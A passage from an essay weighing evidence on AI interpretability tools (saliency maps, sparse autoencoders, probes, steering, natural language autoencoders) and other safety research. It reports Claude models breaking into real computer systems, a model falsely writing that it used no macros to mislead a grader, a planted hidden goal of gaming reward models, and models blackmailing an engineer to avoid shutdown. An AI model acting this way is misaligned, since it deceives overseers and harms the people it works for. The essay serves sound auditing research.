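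This looks like Nanda's change of strategy a year later, but Nanda's team was disappointed with the old approach, while Lindsey mainly argues that demand for interpretability has grown. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was thinking when it did so. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out. OpenAI, for example, has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

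Growing need justifies working on a problem, but it isn't evidence that the tools are ready. On Lindsey's timetable, work would pay off within six to 18 months, between June 2027 and June 2028. Even if everything goes to plan, some of it will arrive too late for Amodei's goal of "by 2027", even if that means the end of the year.

### Who overstated the results

The most extreme claim in this record came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023, it sent the US president a statement about the "black box" problem, the difficulty of knowing why an AI model reaches its conclusions. The firm said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament, and one of its partners, Martin Casado, made it at a US Senate forum.

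Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and was arguing against restrictions on open models. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords inquiry, the firm praised open source for freeing academics from the limits of proprietary platforms. This benefit may be real, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain a model's decisions. If legislators believed the black-box problem was solved, however, they would have one less reason to regulate.

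The claim would have been true only if researchers could explain the logic behind an ordinary decision by a leading model. In late 2023, Anthropic's best-known result was for a one-layer model. Nanda responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation".

Several well-known people signed the statement, including Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. Their later comments appear in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the statement and that it was clearly incorrect, but that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that it was untrue.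 As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody involved has corrected the record with either government.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to be more worried about AI, guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be. This estimate is no easier to check than a claim that the technique has matured. They don't say what unit they are measuring progress in, so no future result could prove it wrong. Funders should be as wary of estimates like this as they are of claims of maturity.

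#### How others repeated the 2026 award

The award from MIT Technology Review led to milder exaggerations. The entry in *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026) says that new techniques are giving researchers "a glimpse at the inner workings of AI models". It also says that nobody really understands how large language models work, that the field is "split on how far you can go", and that some researchers think the models are too complicated for anyone ever to understand fully. The editors call their ten choices "educated guesses". The same entry includes chain-of-thought monitoring, which involves reading a model's written reasoning and doesn't look inside the model at all.

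Each entry gives a date under the heading "WHEN", and the date for mechanistic interpretability, "Now", could mislead a careful reader. The issue also uses "Now" for scoring embryos by their genes, although one of its own columns reports that professional groups consider such predictions unreliable. Sodium-ion batteries, which people can already buy in some cars, are labeled "3 to 5 years". The label therefore isn't a readiness rating, and "Now" seems to mean only that people are already doing something.

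Other websites dropped most of the caution. Clawdio's *Inside the Machine* (2026) mentions the award and says the field has become "a practical engineering discipline". IntuitionLabs' *Understanding Mechanistic Interpretability in AI Models* uses the award to introduce the claim that the field has "rapidly matured" into a central pillar of AI safety. FoxxeLabs' *Mechanistic Interpretability Breaks Through as 2026's Critical AI Safety Technology* (2026) uses it in an argument about how European companies should comply with the EU's AI law. This last use is potentially the most harmful, since a company might buy a tool believing it satisfies a legal duty.

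AInauten's headline *MIT Names Mechanistic Interpretability a 2026 Breakthrough Technology* credits the university with a choice made by journalists at *MIT Technology Review*. MIT owns the magazine, but the magazine warns that its views are not always those of the university. A reader who sees only the headline might think that MIT's scientists had assessed the technology.

These are four small websites, so they can't show how often people exaggerated the award. They do show that a claim can grow from "a glimpse" to a mature discipline without anyone citing a new experiment.

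#### The researchers' share of the blame

Casper thought that researchers had contributed to such misunderstandings, and mentioned the Andreessen Horowitz claim when discussing the May 2024 paper. One reader called this unfair because Anthropic's team had always been clear that interpretability was far from solved. Another blamed only Andreessen Horowitz. Casper agreed that the team described the remaining problems well, but replied that headline claims, such as the claim that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models, still help create the impression that interpretability is solved.

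The dates do not support that example. Anthropic made its claim about large models in May 2024, months after Andreessen Horowitz had written to the president. Anthropic's October 2023 announcement that engineering was now the main obstacle is a more plausible influence, since a lobbyist could have read it to mean that the science was finished. But by naming the next obstacle, Anthropic also made clear that the problem was still unsolved, and Andreessen Horowitz did not say which advances it meant.

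Most of the overstatement about what interpretability could already do came from people who cited the research. The papers usually contained the necessary caveats, so a funder can correct for much of the exaggeration by reading them. Amodei's count of 30 million features is a small exception.

Researchers' optimism mattered more in their predictions. Anthropic expected engineering to be the main difficulty, and DeepMind's team expected SAE features to make better detectors. Both groups knew the research thoroughly and had no obvious incentive to fool themselves about which experiments would work. Reading the original papers doesn't protect against this kind of error, because the researchers made it too.

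## How interpretability tools performed in tests and release audits

Both groups discovered their mistakes by comparing their tools with simpler ones. Researchers have run tests of this kind since at least 2018, when a team mostly from Google checked whether heat maps like those in DARPA's programme, then popular for explaining image classifiers, depended on the classifier at all.

### Plausible explanations of nothing

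The simplest of these heat maps, or saliency maps, shows the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradients look noisy, so researchers developed ways to clean them up. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient, and another method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a saliency map explains a network, it should change when the network changes. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, working down from the output layer, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled a shirt. A network can memorise such labels but learns nothing general about shoes from them.

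The plain gradient changed a lot under both tests, as it should. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map no matter how many weights were random. The result for the method that multiplies gradients by pixel values depended on how people looked at the map. A bird's outline was still visible after the team scrambled several blocks of layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped matching the original almost immediately. An edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced very similar pictures. People had trusted these maps because they showed the object's outline, which actually came from the photograph.

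The tests can only rule a method out. The gradient passed, which shows that it depends on the network, but it may still pick out the wrong pixels.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it checked a great many points without allowing for chance. If a researcher checks 10,000 points at a one-in-a-thousand threshold, about ten will pass by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of interpretability research still has this problem.

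Méloux and colleagues list published cases in which saliency maps, probes, SAEs and searches for circuits all gave sensible-looking results on networks with random weights. They also ran their own demonstration on BERT, an older Google language model. They trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the probes beat random guessing at every layer. Then they repeated the exercise on 20 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

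p = (1 + number of random copies that did at least as well) / (20 + 1)

By this test, no layer of the real BERT was clearly better than the random copies. With probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were clearly better.

The film-review result is less damning than it sounds. With 20 copies, *p* can't fall below 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer has to beat every copy to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the test could easily miss a modest effect. A random network also scrambles the words it receives without erasing them, so a probe can still learn that "superb" and "awful" leave different traces. The probe detects something real about the review, but its success doesn't show that training taught BERT anything about sentiment. That matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but hardly at all for a monitor that flags dangerous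 requests, because the monitor has to judge the request, not the model.

Méloux and colleagues consider a comparison with random networks the bare minimum. Their more fundamental criticism is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same data. Suppose a network can reach an answer through either of two pathways alone. One researcher finds the first pathway, shows that it reproduces the answer and publishes it as the mechanism, and another does the same with the second. Both explanations pass the usual test. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers specify which questions an explanation must answer and report their uncertainty, as is done in clinical trials.

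*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, but a method with such a low recovery rate needs other evidence in its favour.

### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

SAE features could still make good detectors even if they don't match the model's own concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The researchers tried five ordinary methods on spare data and kept the best one for the final test, as an engineer might. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options, to see whether the final scores rose.

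With plenty of clean data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because a method sometimes scores best on the spare data by luck. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, the SAE probes did not improve the score in any of these conditions.

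A feature's label can be less accurate on unfamiliar data. One feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The feature largely responded to the English phrase.

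The study also shows that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look far more competitive than they are. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that read every token of a text. In this study, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both they and the ordinary probes read only the last token. They won on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could read every token, and on 8.7% when both could.

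Google DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 on a task closer to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors for harmful requests and tested them on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. To make the test harder, they added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to find synonyms for words in a dangerous question. The team had expected a detector that used only a few SAE features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new jailbreaks.

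Detectors built from about 20 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead generalized worse than an ordinary linear probe. The probe scored an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The SAE detectors did nearly as well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs seemed to be discarding information, because a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost only about 0.002 AUROC on familiar data but 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data.

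The 0.999 is a strong result for linear probes, but it doesn't make them ready for use. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would still raise about ten false alarms for every harmful request it caught. A plain linear probe also did much worse on very long prompts in the later tests at DeepMind.

Smith and colleagues did not treat their own experiment as decisive, because a task may not suit SAEs and they came to doubt whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They were more worried that people had so rarely found a task on which SAEs clearly beat a good baseline. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study of 113 datasets, says it is still reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of SAEs, as long as nobody confuses that with believing that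 current ones are great.

### Steering compared with simply asking

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting a concept and of making a model bring it up. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For steering, another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

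score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but any mark of zero brings the score to zero. This rule is sensible because a model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question isn't useful.

One of the simplest methods in the comparison is a difference in means. Researchers average the model's activations on texts that contain the concept, subtract the average on texts that don't, and use the result as a direction:

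*v* = mean(*h* with concept) − mean(*h* without concept)

Researchers detect a concept by checking how far new activations point along its direction *v*. They steer the model by replacing an activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
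| ReFT-r1, the paper's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting was by far the best method for steering, and a difference in means beat SAEs at both tasks. Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17. If that pattern continued, SAEs would fall further behind as models improved, but two small models are weak evidence for a trend.

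Word counting scored 0.914 on detection, so most of that test was easy, probably because a language model had written the examples and used predictable vocabulary. The SAE's low detection score was largely due to its labels. When the researchers picked the feature that best separated labelled examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That choice did not improve steering, however, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, was among the worst at steering. A direction that reveals a concept doesn't necessarily control it, so doing well at one task is poor evidence of doing well at the other.

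Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They matched SAE features to the tags that people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site they used. With these features, SAEs steered the model almost as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. This suggests that the labels were part of the problem. But the method keeps only features that already seem good at steering, so the result applies to an SAE's best features. There may be no good feature for the particular concept someone needs to steer.

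Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow instructions. It is a fair baseline for someone who wants the model to talk about baseball. The objection is stronger when a prompt can't produce the desired behavior. For example, if an auditor wants a model to stop suspecting that it is being tested, telling it that the situation is real might make it more suspicious.

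### Where sparse autoencoders helped

SAEs did better at suggesting things nobody had thought to look for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team fixed the data before its main comparison. The fix probably helped the linear probe that beat the SAEs, so the published gap may slightly understate what SAEs contributed.

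*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a similar case, in which a feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When the researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from about 25% of the official labels. Another feature, which responded mostly to full stops, showed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset were more likely to end with one.

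Ordinary probes could also have found both problems. The researchers ran a simple classifier over a large body of text, looked at the passages it scored highest, and reached the same conclusions. But they did so after the SAE had revealed the problems, and it is much easier to find a problem a second time. One practical advantage of SAEs is that public websites already describe many of their features, so a researcher can browse them in minutes.

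A tool that generates hypotheses can be wrong often and still be useful if someone checks them, but no one checks a detector's outputs this way in a live product.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a flaw hidden in a model, the exercise Amodei described in his essay. They gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a secret goal of doing whatever it believed its training process would reward, even where that process was mistaken. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that grade AI responses. These ranged from harmless biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as a bias against telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on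 47 of them and to hide why.

Four teams then searched for the flaw without knowing what it was. Three of them could inspect the model's internal activity and training data, and all three found the flaw. Between them, they used SAEs, attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer can, and did not find the flaw.

The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth had neither. The result shows that access matters, but it can't separate the value of SAEs from the value of reading the documents that described the flaw.

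Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount later experiments in which AI agents acted as auditors. The agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one whose data did not, so the successful SAE may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. In their own version of the auditing game, SAEs trained on general data didn't reliably help in any configuration. For example, they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the biases.

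Agents that could talk to the model and use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into sentences, identified the model's hidden motive without seeing any training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

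Several features of the tests limit what this success shows. The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had indirect knowledge of the invented documents. The researchers placed it just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found the relevant feature. An NLA two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the general motive. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, a reasonable correction that nonetheless favoured the tool they were testing. When agents could search only the early training data, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

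A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one. The invented documents gave this flaw a name, so the model had a concept that a feature or a sentence could express. A flaw that emerges by accident might consist of many weak habits that nobody has described. The auditors also knew there was a flaw to find and could keep searching until they found it. The game was harder in one respect, because the model had learned to conceal its motive, and a model with an accidental flaw might not conceal anything. Either way, all the teams and agents were looking for the same flaw in the same model, so their success rate can't be used to estimate what share of flaws a similar audit would catch.

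### Interpretability before a release

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the idea that it was being tested, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The method was basically a difference in means. Auditors compared the model's average activations on prompts that suggest a test with those on similar prompts that don't, then subtracted the difference as the model ran. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about DeepMind's change of strategy, Nanda (2025) cites this work as an example of simple steering proving more effective than complicated methods.

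This is probably the clearest case of interpretability improving a release audit, because without steering, the crudest tool, the auditors would have measured a reassuring rate of zero. The true rate could be higher than 8%, but it could also be lower, because pushing activations in an artificial direction can disturb a model in other ways and cause some bad behaviour by itself.

Anthropic used the same idea on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditors steered the model away from the idea of being tested in nine alignment tests. They kept the steering weak enough that the model's answers generally stayed coherent. In six of the tests, neither the NLA nor the model's written reasoning had shown much awareness of being tested before steering. In the other three, both signs of awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger, which suggests the technique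 still worked as intended on a newer model.

The NLA also helped the Opus 4.6 audit team explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, on flimsy evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. The team then suspected the training data and found prompts in it that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

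In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result, and a separate technique supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the auditors concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

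In both cases, ordinary testing had already exposed the strange behaviour, and the NLA helped to explain it. A developer who knows the cause can fix the behaviour, but a release decision also depends on problems that ordinary tests miss. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview provides a better example of such a problem. During training, a task told the model not to use macros (short reusable pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. Nothing in its written output explained why, but the NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

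### How often natural language autoencoders are wrong

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The research paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is much more guarded. They found that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that more training didn't reduce that rate. Given a passage about Korean royal records, for example, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the passage, but nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way.

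The training objective explains part of the problem. The NLA's score is the share of variation in the activations that its description allows a second model to rebuild:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

The NLAs in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8, which means they missed 20% to 40% of the variation. A description can therefore score well and still leave out a fact an auditor needs.

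The closest thing to a published error rate concerns a model's awareness of being tested. For each conversation, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description at each, and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. On ten of 16 sets of test problems, the NLA flagged more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, cites Anthropic's figures for test awareness, which are 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and under 1% of real conversations.

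As a check on false alarms, the researchers looked at 50 real coding sessions and found two flags, or 4%. Both came from conversations about designing tests, so they were understandable mistakes. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, which makes 5% a shaky threshold. The rule of counting any one of 50 descriptions also magnifies small errors. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, the chance of a false flag for the whole conversation would be

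1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The NLA also misses cases. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected any suspicion. Random sampling explains some of this, because the 50 sampled tokens are a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

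The best evidence that the NLA measures something real is that its readings move in the expected direction. They rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when the researchers steered it away. When the researchers rewrote 11 sets of problems to look more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same in every set, though some of the drops were small enough to be noise. An auditor can therefore use an NLA to compare two versions of a test, but shouldn't read 26% as the share of problems on which the model knew it was being tested.

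The amount of text an NLA has to generate also limits its use. It writes about 500 tokens to describe the activations at a single token, so describing a whole 10,000-token conversation would take about five million. The researchers call this impractical for longer transcripts, although AI agents often produce much longer ones. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts to read and can miss a problem in the rest.

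All these results come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the tool's success. But Anthropic released the code and versions of the tool for open models, so outsiders can test them. Another researcher independently developed a very similar method, which makes it less likely that the basic result depends on something peculiar to Anthropic's models.

### Where each tool stands on the four claims

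The table below rates each tool on the four meanings of "interpretability works". The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and the earlier tests of misuse probes in Gemini.

| Tool | Finding is true | Beats simpler tools | Reliable enough for release | Holds on stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | For some methods; others ignore the network | Some look much like an edge detector's output | No | Untested here |
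| Linear probes | Yes for detection; not proof of what a model has learned | Yes against SAEs; about level with prompting | As one layer of a misuse filter, not as clearance | Needs retraining and retesting on each model |
| SAEs | Partly; many features are missing or mislabelled | Rarely, except perhaps for suggesting hypotheses | No | No sign of improvement from a small model to a larger one |
| Steering by a simple difference | Yes, it changes behaviour | No for adding a topic; yes for suppressing awareness of tests | As a check that can reveal a problem | Some success on two generations of Claude |
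| NLAs | Often for themes, less so for details | Yes in one auditing game | No, because the miss rate is unknown | Worked on three Claude models of different strength |

Linear probes and simple steering performed best, and both are older and much simpler than SAEs. Their success is still narrow, because a probe finds only what it was trained to find, and steering against test awareness helps only while the steering direction captures most of that awareness. Anthropic has since found that Claude Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it is being tested often influences its actual choices, so auditors will have to keep checking whether the direction still captures most of that awareness.

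NLAs come closest to what Anthropic's 2027 goal requires, because they can reveal problems that nobody specified in advance. But to claim that they detect most such problems, Anthropic would need to measure how many they miss. The auditing game used one hidden flaw. To show with 95% confidence that an audit misses fewer than one flaw in ten, Anthropic would have to hide at least 29 unrelated flaws and the auditors would have to find them all, since an audit that misses 10% would still find all 29 about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

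## Declared progress in other safety research

Comparisons with other safety research can help show whether interpretability's record is unusually poor or unusually good. The examples range from a four-year programme that ended in its first year to a kind of proof that once took experts years to write and that AI agents now write in bulk.

### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the date of the announcement.

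Leike said that year that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that aligning the next generation of models was a much easier problem. The team therefore planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and run it at enormous scale to align its successors. To make the first automated researcher trustworthy, the team would use AI systems to help judge work that people found too hard to judge. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious internal activity, and the second search depended on interpretability. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

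OpenAI worded this fairly carefully. It acknowledged that success was not guaranteed, and it defined success as evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. An outsider could test for that by surveying the community, although researchers can be convinced and still be wrong. Amodei's 2027 goal has no such test. But OpenAI's announcement was also a job advertisement, and it gave no probability of success.

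Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than 11 months after announcing it. Leike wrote at the time that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nobody has met the goal so far, but the deadline is still seven months away and another group could in principle meet it.

OpenAI broke its promise of compute much sooner. Fortune (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One source said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or some other split. These sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but Leike also complained publicly that the team had struggled to get compute.

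The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if kept in full, it was smaller than it sounded. If the company had one unit of compute in the first year and doubled it annually, it would have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units over the four years. A team that received 0.2 units a year would get 0.8 / 15, or about 5% of the total. With 0.05 units a year, it would get 1.3%.

When a declaration sets a deadline, the promised staff, money and equipment are usually the first things an outsider can check. Nobody could have known in 2023 whether OpenAI would solve alignment by 2027, but by early 2024 a funder could have asked how much compute its alignment team had received.

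#### What the team published

The team's best-known experiment dealt with supervision. People who oversee a superhuman AI will be less capable than it is, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a weak model teaching a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, mistakes included, and measured how much of the difference between the two models survived:

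share of gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) / (strong model taught correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60% and GPT-4 would score 90% after learning from correct answers, GPT-4 recovers half the gap by scoring 75% after learning from the weak model's answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the researchers trained it to favor its own confident answers. This showed that a strong model doesn't simply copy the weak model's errors. But the method recovered much less of the gap in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the tested task closest to how developers align models in practice.

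The experiment left the harder part of the question open. Burns and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could measure how much performance was lost by training on a weak model's labels, but the supervisors of a superhuman system won't have correct answers to compare against. GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about the subjects tested, so the weak labels may only have elicited knowledge already in the model. In addition, no model in the experiment was trying to mislead its teacher. This is roughly a level 3 result on NASA's scale, which is respectable for a team that existed for less than a year but far short of the announcement's goal.

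The team also trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, although SAEs have since rarely beaten simpler detectors. Superalignment's central idea, automating alignment research, has done better. Anthropic's automated researchers, which improved other models' scores on safety benchmarks, are an early version of what Sutskever and Leike proposed. Superalignment deserves some credit for this if Project Loon, which tried to provide internet access from balloons, deserves credit for Starlink's success.

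### Training Claude to give reasons

Leike moved to Anthropic and contributed to a study of alignment training there. The study started from a set of fictional dilemmas that Anthropic had published in 2025. In one, an AI agent reads emails revealing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour away. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

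| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Good advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

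The most surprising success came from the advice conversations, in which the user has to decide whether to break a rule and the AI only gives advice. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely imitated the test. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it helps to teach a model why an action is right as well as which action to take.

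Training on imitations of the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. For example, suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in each of 100 kinds of situation, and the test covers five of them. Training that fixes only those five cuts the misbehaviour rate on the test from 10% to zero, but the overall rate falls only to 9.5%. The developer also loses a useful warning sign, because the test no longer detects the remaining problem.

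Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike that training, it misbehaved far more often than later models do. This is a reason to distrust the 0% it scored in its release audit, in addition to its ability to recognise tests.

The advice seems to have had a broader effect, since the model trained on it did best overall among the experimental models on the wider audit. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their training data on the same three tests, and the best of many versions usually scores well partly by luck. The wider audit gives some protection against this, though Anthropic built that as well. The post's opening summary slightly overstates the results by saying that the advice reduced misbehaviour "to zero", when the details imply about 1%.

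A second approach was to train a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and similar gains persisted through a later stage of training in which the developers rewarded good results.

Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the dilemmas. The methods have not prevented harmful behaviour in other settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. One case involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*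 (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, as well as to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

An early version may not have had all of its alignment training, and Kutasov and colleagues wrote that their methods were only part of the solution and did not guarantee safety. The incidents still show that a score of 0% on three fictional dilemmas is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a different kind of temptation. They also fit Lindsey's remark in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

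Kutasov and colleagues reported the weakness in their first method themselves, but in other fields outsiders have usually reported such problems. Athalye and colleagues (2018), Tramèr and colleagues (2020) and Nasr and colleagues (2025) independently re-examined a total of 34 published defences against adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail. At most two of the defences were as strong as claimed. People who re-examine defences may choose ones they already doubt, so the true share of sound defences is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher before a funder could rely on an inventor's own figures.

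### When a safety score measures general ability

Claims of progress can also mislead when every number is correct. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Safetywashing*, which examines whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure something else.

They first gathered dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. From these they calculated one capability score for each model, using the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models (its first principal component). They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

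rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

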